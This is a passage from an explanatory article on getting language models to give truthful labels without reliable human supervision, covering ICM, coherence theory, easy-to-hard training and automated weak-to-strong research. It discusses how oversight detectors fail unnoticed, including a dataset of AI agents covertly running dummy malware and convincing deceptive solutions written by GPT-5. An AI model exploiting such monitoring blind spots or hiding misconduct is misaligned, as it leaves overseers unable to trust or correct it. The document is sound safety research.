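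The search often got stuck on a bad set of labels when every example started with a random label, while starting with no labels gave the model too little context about the task. In a test with 128 examples, the search took two to four rounds per example. The finished labels can be used as worked examples in a prompt or as training data for fine-tuning.

### Results on four tasks

The main tests used three public datasets. In TruthfulQA, the model judges whether answers are correct for questions that people often get wrong because of a misconception. In GSM8K-verification, it judges whether solutions to school maths problems are correct, and in Alpaca, it decides which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless. The models were pretrained versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters for maths and 70 billion for the other two. Wen and colleagues added a fourth task, telling which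 of two blog posts a man had written, because language models are much better at this than people.

| Task | Zero-shot prompting | CCS | Training on GPT-4o's labels | Training on the dataset's labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 81.9% | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| GSM8K-verification | 48% | 67.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | About 65% | – | 77.0% | 80.5% | 79.7% |

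ICM came within about a point of training on correct labels for TruthfulQA, maths and gender. For Alpaca, one crowdworker labelled each training comparison, and ICM beat training on those labels by 2.5 points. The test labels were the majority view of four people, so ICM predicted a group's opinion better than training on single opinions did. Some of the crowdworkers' errors were presumably random, and nobody measured how many were systematic.

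Five people also labelled some of the blog posts. They were right 60% of the time on a sample of the test posts and 53.8% on the training examples. Their labels never broke the rule about pairs, which shows that the rule is easy to satisfy.

Wen and colleagues write that they at first thought the results were too good to be true. They reran the method on a copy of the data without labels, and a co-author reproduced the findings on another model using separate code.

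### A reward model and an assistant without human labels

Wen and colleagues next used ICM to train a chatbot. They took nearly 400,000 comparisons from the data behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and removed the human labels. ICM labelled 6,000 of the comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on those, used it to label the rest, and then trained a final reward model on the full set. This final model scored higher on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, than one trained on the human labels. The researchers then used each of these two reward models to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. Another of Anthropic's reward models rated the assistant trained without human labels higher in 60% of comparisons.

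A revised version of the paper, which used the more capable Claude 4 Sonnet, reports a more mixed result. The two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better. It also learned faster, and on chat it learned 2.5 times as fast.

Reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons labelled by ICM clearly beat those trained on 512 human labels. Compared with training on 5,000 human labels, ICM was slightly ahead for Claude 3.5 Haiku but behind for Claude 4 Sonnet. Most of the reward models were close to chance on two difficult parts of RewardBench, where Claude 4 Sonnet with 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Good human labels can therefore add something that the model's own labels lack, and in this comparison the stronger model benefited more from them.

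A reward model, not people, scored both pairs of assistants. If it shares a mistaken preference with the reward models it is comparing, the test cannot reveal the mistake.

### What each term contributed

Removing the consistency rules made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended with the same label for every example. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability is mainly responsible for the method's results and that the rules mainly prevent such collapses. The starting labels mattered less. On TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell only moderately when every starting label was wrong.

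The researchers also checked whether the models were insensitive to wrong labels. They took correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was only as accurate as ICM's labels. Models given these labels as examples did worse than models given ICM's.

In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, random errors did less harm than systematic ones. Results with ICM probably differ because its labels come from the same model that learns from them. Wen and colleagues suspect that these labels match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the remaining errors are mistakes the model would make anyway, and training on them does little new damage but cannot correct them.

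### Private tastes and long inputs

Wen and colleagues built a dataset of poem pairs for an imagined developer who loves poems about the sun, so the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. Mentioning the sun is not salient to the model when it judges poems, and nothing in the unlabelled pairs indicates that the developer prefers it. A few labelled pairs could have revealed the preference, even if some of the labels were wrong. ICM can therefore recover what a labeller meant only if the model would interpret the task description the same way the labeller does.

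The second limit is that all the labelled examples have to fit into one prompt, which had room for about 160 comparisons from Alpaca. The revised paper gives a variant for longer inputs. The variant divides the examples into groups, fine-tunes a copy of the model on the labels of all groups but one, and has this copy relabel the remaining group. If labels contradict each other, it keeps the one with the highest probability and changes the others to fit.

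Wen and colleagues add in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary on Anthropic's website, that the method gives limited control over how the trained model behaves. People still have to describe the task and, according to the paper, check whether the model interprets the description as they intended.

### How much simple methods achieve

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of ICM the results depend on by using much simpler methods on the same datasets.

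The simplest method was to put a few examples with random labels into the prompt. The labels carry no information, but the examples show the model what kind of question to expect and how to answer it. Another method, bootstrapping, used the model's predictions from one round as the example labels for the next. The researchers began with zero-shot predictions, used those as labels in prompts with eight examples, and then used the new predictions as labels in prompts with 128. They also combined bootstrapping with a consistency requirement. For example, if a maths problem had several proposed solutions, they marked the highest-scoring one as correct, along with any others that reached the same answer, and marked the rest as wrong. If no solution scored above a threshold, they marked them all as wrong.

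Each method's score is the share of the gap it closed between an untrained model and one trained on correct labels. The ranges span the results on the different datasets.

| Source of the labels | Labels used as examples in a prompt | Labels used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

With Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled prompts. Much of the gap therefore came from the model not recognising the task, which almost any example can fix. Correct labels helped more on the maths task, where accuracy reached about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones.

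Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping and consistency were the most useful parts of ICM. This overlaps with the finding that mutual predictability mattered most, despite the apparent conflict. Bootstrapping predicts each new label from existing ones, so the labels tend to become more predictable from one another even though no one calculates a score. The result is evidence against needing ICM's elaborate search, but not against predictability itself. In the comments on the post announcing ICM, a researcher who mentored the follow-up also says they have become more sceptical that mutual predictability is essential. A probe the team built on the same principle did about as well as CCS.

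A further problem with the TruthfulQA result is that, according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule used the correct labels. Two answers to a question had to receive the same label if both were right or both were wrong, and different labels otherwise. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host its national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers. Under the rule, these four answers must share a label, so a model that knows only that London is wrong also labels the other three correctly. Nobody has measured how much this raised ICM's score of 90.9%. CCS, which scored 63.0%, does not use this rule.

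When the training sets grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, the simple methods fell behind fine-tuning on correct labels, which gained about ten points. The methods without labels mostly gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. The researchers think so many correct labels teach the model something new, whereas elicitation only brings out what it has already learned. They did not test ICM at this size.

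They could not reproduce ICM's own results either. With the published code and settings, the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. Knowing when to stop would again have required correct labels. Other researchers told them of similar problems. However, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei report that ICM beat both pretrained models and chatbots at labelling moral judgements on three datasets.

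The search is also slow, because checking one new label means recomputing the probability of every existing one. Labelling *n* examples takes at least *n*²/2 runs of the model, which is about 33,000 for 256 examples and 3.3 million for 2,560. With the 70-billion-parameter model, labelling 256 examples took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

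Shrivastava and colleagues warn that their own methods had ideal conditions too, with balanced datasets and no feature more salient than the truth. (The next section covers tests without these conditions.)

### Coherence as joint probability

Neither study explains why labels that fit together should be true. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, propose a theory. They consider a set of questions with one answer *a* to each, and define the coherence of the answers as

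χ = log₂ P(*a*₁) + log₂ P(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + log₂ P(*a*₃ | *a*₁, *a*₂) + ….

This is the logarithm of the joint probability the model gives to all the answers. The definition assumes that the order of the questions does not matter, which is only roughly true of real language models.

In their example, the two questions are which sauce someone puts on burgers and which sauce they dip fries in. The model gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise for both, and 0.175 to each of four other combinations, which have mustard or something else on the burger and ketchup or something else for the fries. Mayonnaise is the least likely answer to each question on its own, at 0.3 against 0.35 for either alternative. But mayonnaise for both is the most likely combination, so it is the most coherent pair of answers, with χ = −1.74 against −2.51 for each of the other four.

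The most coherent answers also have the shortest description in an efficient code based on the model's probabilities. Such a code uses about −log₂ *p* bits for a message of probability *p*, so the mayonnaise pair takes 1.74 bits and each of the other pairs takes 2.51. Statistical methods often penalise long descriptions because a rule that needs many exceptions is likely to fail on new cases.

ICM's mutual predictability differs slightly from coherence because the model predicts each answer from all the others, not only the earlier ones. This can change which answers score highest. Suppose the probability of mayonnaise for both is only 0.01, and the other four combinations share the rest equally. Each mayonnaise answer still predicts the other with certainty, so the pair has the highest possible mutual predictability, 0, against −2 for any other pair. But its coherence is −6.6, against −2.0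 for any other pair. Mutual predictability can therefore be high for answers that predict one another even if the model gives the whole set a low probability.

### What the theory guarantees

The guarantee applies to a developer who has *N* correct labels and chooses the answers that best combine agreement with those labels and a short description. If the true answers take *L* bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

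accuracy ≥ 1 − √((4*L* + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / *N*).

Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and the true answers take only 100 bits to encode using the model's probabilities, which means the model gives each true answer a probability of about 99.3% on average. With 1,000 correct labels and δ = 0.05, the formula guarantees 36% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. With 4,000 labels it guarantees 68%, and with no labels, as in ICM, it provides no guarantee.

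The main theorem favours defining the description length with the model whose predictions are closest to the process that generates the true answers, and Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best available choice. But the theorem requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than *L*, so when *L* is 100, it concerns bad outcomes with a probability far below 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Qiu and colleagues also note that the choice with the best guaranteed minimum need not be the best in practice, and they did not compare it with other penalties.

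To extend the theory to methods without labels, they conjecture that a pretrained model already contains the information from correct labels in its training data. If so, and if the number of unlabelled questions is right, maximising coherence alone would have the same effect as balancing it against those labels. Their argument for this is heuristic.

Their experiments are small. In one, a model with a billion parameters answered school maths problems and repeatedly revised its answers based on its answers to other problems. Accuracy on separate test problems rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%. In another, a model with 0.6 billion parameters judged solutions that GPT-5 had written to difficult maths problems, some deliberately wrong but convincing. The smaller model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones. But when the researchers measured how much the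 solutions to related problems helped predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. It is unclear whether this measure would work for errors that a model makes without being told to.

### If the most coherent answers are a common misconception

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the set of ten answers that follow from a common misconception, 0.3 to the set of ten correct answers, and 0.01 to each of 30 muddled sets. The coherence is −1.3 for the misconception set, −1.7 for the correct set and −6.6 for each muddled set, so the most coherent answers are wrong. If no two sets have nine answers in common, any nine answers from the misconception set or the correct set determine the tenth. These two sets then have equal mutual predictability, and ICM's result may depend on its random starting labels. Logical rules do not help, because neither set contradicts itself.

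Qiu and colleagues reply to this objection that a pretrained model's knowledge makes most of the coherent falsehoods improbable. They say that for the method to work, the truth must be more coherent than the average set of answers drawn from the model. The example meets this condition, since the average coherence is about −3.0 and the truth scores −1.7. But the search selects the most coherent set, which is still the misconception. The condition would need to compare the truth with the most coherent false set, and checking that requires knowing which of the two is true.

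ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA suggests that it often chooses the truth over familiar misconceptions, although the leak in the consistency rule weakens this evidence. People have also already identified the misconceptions in that dataset, so a model's training text probably includes corrections. It would include none for an error that nobody has noticed. The mentor of Shrivastava's team likewise thinks the important untested case is one in which a model knows what people want to hear but believes something else.

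Another experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows that coherence can favour something unrelated to truth. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific and four emotional questions, then revised its answers 2,048 times so that they would fit together. All 12 scientific answers gradually took on the style of the four emotional ones, and one about photosynthesis eventually included the phrase "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers chose this set-up because it showed the effect most clearly, and they measured style rather than accuracy.

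More questions can help if some of them expose the misconception. Suppose the model gives the correct answer to an eleventh question a probability of 0.95 alongside the ten true answers, but only 0.5 alongside the ten false ones. The true answers then have a joint probability of 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. The false ones reach only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 with either answer to the new question, so the true answers become the most coherent. This works only if the model connects the eleventh question with the other ten. If it gives the correct answer the same probability in both cases, the false answers still have the higher joint probability.

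## Testing the methods where truth is not the most salient feature

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) and internal coherence maximisation avoid biased labels by using no labels. Easy-to-hard generalisation uses labels only for easy questions, which the labeller can label reliably. A model could fit these labels by learning to imitate the labeller or by learning to answer correctly, so it takes experiments to find out how often a model trained on them also answers hard questions correctly.

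### Training on easy questions

An optimistic early result came from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Their main measure, Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR), resembles performance gap recovered, but its floor is the score of the untrained model instead of a weak teacher's score:

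SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained).

All three terms are scores on hard questions.

Hase and colleagues mainly tested Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on school and college science questions, maths problems and trivia. "Training" often meant only putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. They defined difficulty in several ways, such as by school grade or number of reasoning steps, and SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. In one test, another model, Mixtral, answered college science questions after seeing ten examples. Its accuracy stayed between 52.8% and 55.3% whether the examples came from college, high school, eighth grade or third grade.

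Easy questions also have cleaner labels. When the researchers made 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels wrong, a probe trained on the easy questions did better on hard test questions than one trained on the hard questions. They varied only the error rate. If the labeller's errors on hard questions are systematic, the case for training on easy questions should be stronger, because a student can't average those errors out.

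A high SGR means little if training on hard questions barely raises the score. With the 13-billion-parameter model, SGR on college science was 75%, and the scores after easy and hard training differed by at most 0.4 points, so training on hard questions had raised the score by less than two points. Shrivastava and colleagues found that even randomly labelled examples closed much of a similar gap, so a few examples may help mainly by showing the model what the task is. Hase and colleagues reject this explanation because examples from one dataset helped with questions from another, but both datasets consisted of multiple-choice science questions. Transfer also weakened as the gap in difficulty grew. In one comparison on college questions, SGR fell from 74% with eighth-grade examples to 57% with third-grade ones.

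Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less encouraging conclusion. They measured difficulty by how models perform, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method gives each question a difficulty β and each test-taker an ability θ, and sets the probability of a correct answer at 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)). A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one more point of ability raises this to 73%. They fitted the difficulties and abilities to the published results of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets. They then sorted each dataset's questions into ten groups by difficulty and fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time.

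Fine-tuning helped less as the gap in difficulty between the training and test groups grew, and some models ended up worse than before fine-tuning. On the MMLU-Pro exam questions, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on the neighbouring groups but much less well on the harder half. On school maths, transfer was better for Qwen models but not for Llama models.

Kordi and colleagues think that earlier studies overestimated transfer because they used human judgements of difficulty, which correspond poorly to difficulty for models. A set of questions that people find hard may include many that are easy for a model. But a developer with a fallible labeller needs to know which questions people can label correctly, and human judgements of difficulty are closer to measuring that. Some of the questions people can label correctly will be hard for models, so the training set would cover a wider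 range of difficulty for models than any one of Kordi's groups.

The studies also started from different models. Hase and colleagues mainly used pretrained models, which may need examples to recognise a task. Kordi and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, which probably had less to gain from examples of any difficulty.

### What the usual tests leave out

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tests easy-to-hard methods and methods that use no labels under less favourable conditions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), who summarise the work in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual datasets are unrealistically convenient because they often contain no feature more salient than truth, have equal numbers of true and false examples, and include only questions with a definite answer.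 The researchers built datasets that each lack one of these conveniences.

Each method could use a pretrained model, unlabelled examples of the hard task and correctly labelled examples of a much easier task. The model was Llama 3.1, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and it judged statements without step-by-step reasoning.

| Method | Labels it uses | How it scores a statement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting (baseline) | None | Compares the model's probabilities for "true" and "false" |
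| Prompting with random examples (baseline) | Random | The same, after some examples |
| Bootstrapped prompting | The model's own, from earlier rounds | The same, after some examples |
| Random probe (baseline) | None | Reads the activations along a random direction |
| CCS and principal-component probes | None | Read a direction that separates contrast pairs |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Correct, for comparisons such as which number is larger | Reads the direction learned from the easy task |
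| Prompting with correct examples (ceiling) | Correct, for the hard task | Compares the model's probabilities after the examples |
| Probe with correct labels (ceiling) | Correct, for the hard task | Reads the direction learned from the hard task |

The ceilings help explain a poor score. If a ceiling is also low, the model may not know the answers, but if it is high, the model has the information and the method failed to elicit it.

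The researchers used correct answers to make two choices about the probes, which a developer without those answers could not do. They read the activations at the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary maths problems. For probes trained without labels, they also chose which end of the direction meant "true" by checking which choice scored better.

### Opinions, politics and toxic comments

In the maths test, each prompt contained a school maths problem with one right and one wrong solution, and the method had to identify the right one. The researchers then added a sentence saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers instead added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when they changed its tense,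 most stayed within 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy more because it is more salient to the model.

A 10-point drop in accuracy can mean that the method often follows the professor. Suppose a method that is right on 80% of ordinary problems adopts the professor's answer on a third of them. That answer is right half the time, so the method's accuracy falls to ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 50% = 70%.

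The professor in this test was right only half the time, which made it easy to see when a method tracked the professor's opinion instead of the truth. If a labeller were right on 90% of questions, a method that tracked their opinion would score 90% and appear to work well.

The next test used LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than correctness, as they should. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, every method's answers still matched political leaning better, except those from certain combinations of probes, described below.

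The results were similar for comments on news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

Describing the task clearly was therefore not enough to direct most methods to the right feature. This is a problem for any method that relies on the model to interpret a description, including internal coherence maximisation. Training on correct labels for an easy task, comparing numbers, did not solve the problem either, possibly because these comparisons have no political leaning and so do not penalise a probe that also responds to politics.

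### Unbalanced training sets

Someone looking for rare events, such as malicious code, will have far more harmless examples than harmful ones. The way CCS normalises activations gives a theoretical reason to expect this imbalance to harm it. Suppose that, along some direction, a true statement adds 1 to the activation, a false one subtracts 1, and ending in "yes" adds 3. If every claim in the training set is false, every "yes" version has a value of 3 − 1 = 2. Subtracting their average, which is also 2, leaves zero, so the normalisation removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between "yes" and "no".

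The results on maths solutions only partly fit this argument. CCS and the principal-component method did much worse when trained only on correct solutions than when trained on a balanced set, but they did as well or better when trained only on wrong solutions. The argument implies that both unbalanced sets should hurt performance, and Canavan and colleagues call the result surprising.

The next task, which was more realistic, was to detect malicious sequences of ten computer commands. In every sequence an AI agent was carrying out an assigned task, and in the malicious ones it also downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. Methods without labels did poorly even when half the training sequences were harmless, apparently because features such as length were more salient. They often did worse when the training set was unbalanced.

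When the training sets were 99% or 100% safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75. This probe is trained on simple comparisons rather than these training sets, so the imbalance cannot affect it. It detected malicious commands fairly well in the 70-billion-parameter model, with an AUROC of 0.87, but reached only 0.67 in the smaller model, where CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

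A method could score well on this dataset without detecting anything malicious. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones, so a method could use that difference in style to tell them apart.

### Questions with no right answer

A useful method should also indicate when the model has no definite answer. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones, and intermediate scores to political claims.

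They measured this by the share of the total variation in scores that comes from the maths solutions:

relative confidence = ½Var(*G*) / (½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(*μ*_G − *μ*_P)²).

*G* stands for the scores of the maths solutions, *P* for the scores of the political claims, Var for the variance and *μ* for the average. Suppose a method gives +1 to correct solutions, −1 to an equal number of wrong ones and 0 to every political claim. Its relative confidence is 0.5/0.5, or 100%. If it instead gives +1 to half of the political claims and −1 to the other half, its relative confidence falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5), or 50%.

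Every method except the ceilings scored below 60%, even though some ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. If the averages for maths and politics are equal, a score below 60% means that the variance for the political claims was more than two-thirds of the variance for the maths solutions. Bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. CCS mainly separated the maths from the politics, which lowered its score because the formula penalises a difference between the averages.

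The researchers trained the ceiling probe to score political claims halfway between true and false, and it did well. But maths solutions and political claims look so different that the probe may have learned to recognise politics rather than doubt. The researchers acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic. The overconfidence still matters for biased labels, because a developer who wants to send doubtful cases to experts needs scores that identify them.

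### Combining probes and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried to improve on these results by training a probe simultaneously on unlabelled hard examples, with the CCS loss, and on labelled easy examples, with an ordinary supervised loss. They hoped that the hard examples would bring out the features that matter in the task and that the easy labels would exclude the irrelevant ones.

They also built ensembles, which add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes. Some ensembles used random directions and others used principal components. Even if the most salient direction represents political leaning, one of the others might represent truth.

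Consensus weighting is one rule for weighting the probes in an ensemble. The program adds probes one at a time and reverses any that agrees with the existing ensemble on at most half of the examples. This has the same weakness as selecting reporters that agree with one another. If more of the probes respond to political leaning than to truth, the consensus will reflect political leaning.

The other rule uses the easy labels. It weights each probe in proportion to exp((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1), where AUROC is the probe's score on the easy task. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. But if one probe scores 0.9 and the other 127 are at chance, the good probe gets only about 30% of the total weight.

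Ensembles of principal components were the only methods that avoided following political leaning on LIAR, but they still followed toxicity on the news comments. Neither remedy worked reliably across the datasets. Canavan and colleagues also tried Laurito and colleagues' cluster normalisation on the maths problems that included a professor's opinion, but it brought no appreciable improvement.

Canavan and colleagues did not test any method that fine-tunes the model, so they did not cover the full procedure of internal coherence maximisation. They also did not test weak-to-strong methods such as the confidence loss, or consistency requirements more sophisticated than those in CCS and bootstrapping. Requiring the same answer to two wordings of a statement would probably not have helped on LIAR, because rewording a statement usually doesn't change its political leaning. Rules that relate different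 statements might do better, since two statements with the same leaning can contradict each other.

### Failures that nobody notices

Canavan and colleagues could measure all these failures because they had correct labels for the test questions. Developers most want these methods for tasks where nobody has correct labels, so they may test a method on a standard benchmark instead. But the maths results show that a method can do well on ordinary problems and much worse once the prompt includes an opinion.

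Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the detector has learned to recognise actions that look illegal to people, it will miss these violations. The developer will see no reports, just as if there were no violations, and the failure might remain hidden until it caused a catastrophe.

The researchers recommend testing on datasets that reproduce the difficulties of the intended use. They add that real tasks may have difficulties that no one thought to include.

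*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, the UK AISI paper on using AI agents for safety research, describes a more general version of the problem. Some tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement on them is systematically wrong. One example is deciding how much a set of experiments reveals about whether a new model is safe. Training agents on human ratings of such work would reward whatever looks right to the raters, so a developer might instead train them on an easier, related task, called a training proxy.

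Suppose the developer wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is being honest. As a proxy, the developer could train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since both tasks seem to require an understanding of how models behave. But if those tests do not measure honesty reliably, the agent could predict their results perfectly and still design poor experiments. The developer chose a proxy because nobody could reliably grade the agent's experiments, so nobody can directly measure whether the skill transferred either.

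Some people expect training on a wide enough range of checkable tasks to carry over to tasks that are hard to check. One piece of evidence for this is that models have become good at writing, which has no clear criteria. UK AISI replies that people can judge writing reliably even if they cannot define what makes it good. Training on human feedback could therefore explain why models write well, so their success at writing gives little reason to expect similar success where human feedback is misleading.

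In most sciences, later work exposes many of the mistakes that reviewers miss. UK AISI argues that safety research cannot rely on this, because a system wrongly judged safe could be deployed and cause harm before anyone found the mistake.

UK AISI suggests two solutions. One is to understand generalisation well enough to predict which training proxies will work, without having to grade the real task. Research on the difficulty of training examples suggests that we are some way from that understanding. Kordi and colleagues list five earlier studies of language models. Some favour training on easy examples, some favour the hardest, and one favours examples that match the test questions in difficulty.

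The other is to get better at grading the real task, for example by splitting it into questions that people find easier to judge. Some of those questions will still require difficult judgements. The answers also have to be combined, which is hard when they share assumptions. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of being wrong about whether a model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If the studies all depend on a single assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is 20%. Similarly, a labeller is much less likely to get every wording of a problem wrong if their errors are independent than if they occur together.

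UK AISI proposes testing progress on either approach with tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, or with completed research whose results are too recent to be in a model's training data. Developers can use such tests to rule out methods that fail. Passing is weaker evidence that a method works, because someone already knows the answers to these tasks, and the method may still fail on questions whose answers nobody knows.

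## Automated search for weak-to-strong methods

In a weak-to-strong experiment, the researchers have the correct answers, so a program can score any training method automatically. AI agents can then try one method after another and build on whatever scores well. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe a search of this kind, which Anthropic published in April 2026. (Jiaxin Wen also led the work on internal coherence maximisation.)

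### Nine agents and a scoring server

The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies is better. On a similar task, OpenAI's student models had almost never recovered more than 20% of the gap with plain fine-tuning.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods:

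- training on all the teacher's labels
- training only on the labels the teacher was confident about
- an unsupervised method that starts from the student's own zero-shot predictions
- training the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge.

The best result was a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23, where 0 means no better than the teacher and 1 means as good as training on correct labels.

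Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem. Each had its own isolated workspace, but they shared a forum for findings and a store for code. Only a separate server held the correct labels, and it returned a PGR for any predictions an agent submitted. After five more days and 800 agent-hours, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. The search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison was uneven. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, and these two were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the researchers' code.

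Each agent also received a deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without separate directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the human PGR, so below 0.7.

Wen and colleagues describe five methods in detail, with scores between 0.62 and 0.93, but do not explain how the method that scored 0.97 worked.

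### Rewarding answers that survive a swap

The method that scored 0.93 starts with contrast-consistent search, the probe that looks for truth in a model's activations without labels. The probe needs pairs of inputs with opposite answers, and the program makes them by showing the same two replies in both orders. If the first reply is better in one order, the second is better in the other. The method then goes through these steps:

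1. It trains a probe on each layer of the student and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The probe cannot tell which of its two groups means "the first reply is better", so the program chooses the reading that agrees with most of the teacher's labels.
2. It gives each training example a weight. If the probe and the teacher agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is the lower one multiplied by a small factor.
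3. It draws a sample of examples according to these weights and trains the student on the sample once, showing every pair in both orders.
4. It adjusts the student further without using labels, by rewarding answers that are confident and do not depend on the order of the replies.
5. It repeats all this from 16 random starting points and combines the 16 students.

Suppose the probe's confidence is 0.9, the teacher's is 0.7 and the small factor is 0.1. An example on which they agree gets a weight of 0.9, and one on which they disagree gets 0.07, so the student trains on the first about 13 times as often.

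The label-free adjustment relies on a consistency requirement. Let *p*₁ be the probability the student gives to reply A being better when A comes first, and *p*₂ the probability it gives to reply B being better when B comes first. These should add up to one, so *p*₁ = 1 − *p*₂. The program scores each pair as

(1 − |*p*₁ − (1 − *p*₂)|) × |2*p*₁ − 1|.

The first factor measures symmetry and the second measures confidence. To raise the average score, the program picks a small random change to the student's adjustable weights. It measures the score on 200 unlabelled training pairs with the change added and again with it subtracted, then moves the weights towards whichever version scored higher.

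The table shows the scores of four judges on a pair in which reply A is better but reply B is longer.

| Judge | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | Symmetry | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the better reply | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Prefers whichever reply comes first | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prefers the longer reply | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

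A judge that always prefers the longer reply is wrong about this pair but scores as well as the judge that is right. Swapping two replies does not change which is longer, so the length-based judge's answers are perfectly symmetric. The same is true of a judge that prefers a confident tone or flattery. Farquhar and colleagues' proof about contrast-consistent search applies here because any feature that flips when the order changes can earn the highest score.

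Symmetry can correct a preference for one position, the bias that Chua and colleagues' training hardly affected. The program also uses both orders when the finished student answers a question. If the student gives the first reply a probability of 0.9 with A first and 0.6 with B first, the program averages 0.9 and 1 − 0.6, which gives A a probability of 0.65. It then drops the highest and lowest 15% of the 16 students' answers and combines the rest.

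For any other bias, the method depends on the probe disagreeing with the teacher. If both favour long replies, they agree on the wrong label when the longer reply is worse, and the program gives that label a high weight. The label-free adjustment then makes the student more confident in whatever rule it has learned. Wen and colleagues do not break down the score of 0.93 by step, so it is unclear how much of it came from symmetry, from the probe or from combining 16 students.

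### Learning how often the teacher is wrong

The method that scored 0.78 learns a model of the labeller's mistakes from the data instead of starting from a known bias such as hyperbolic discounting. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the student's prediction.

The untrained student first judges every pair under several prompts, for instance three wordings in both orders, which gives six judgements. Their average provides a prior probability π that A is better. The program then describes each example by four features: the teacher's confidence, the student's average judgement, how much the six judgements vary, and whether student and teacher agree. From these it estimates two rates. One, *t*, is how often the teacher prefers A when A really is better. The other, *f*, is how often the teacher prefers A when B is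 better. If the teacher has chosen A, then

P(A is better) = *t*π / (*t*π + *f*(1 − π)).

Suppose the teacher chooses A, the student gives A only a 20% chance, and the teacher is unreliable on examples like this one, with *t* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.4. The probability that A is better is

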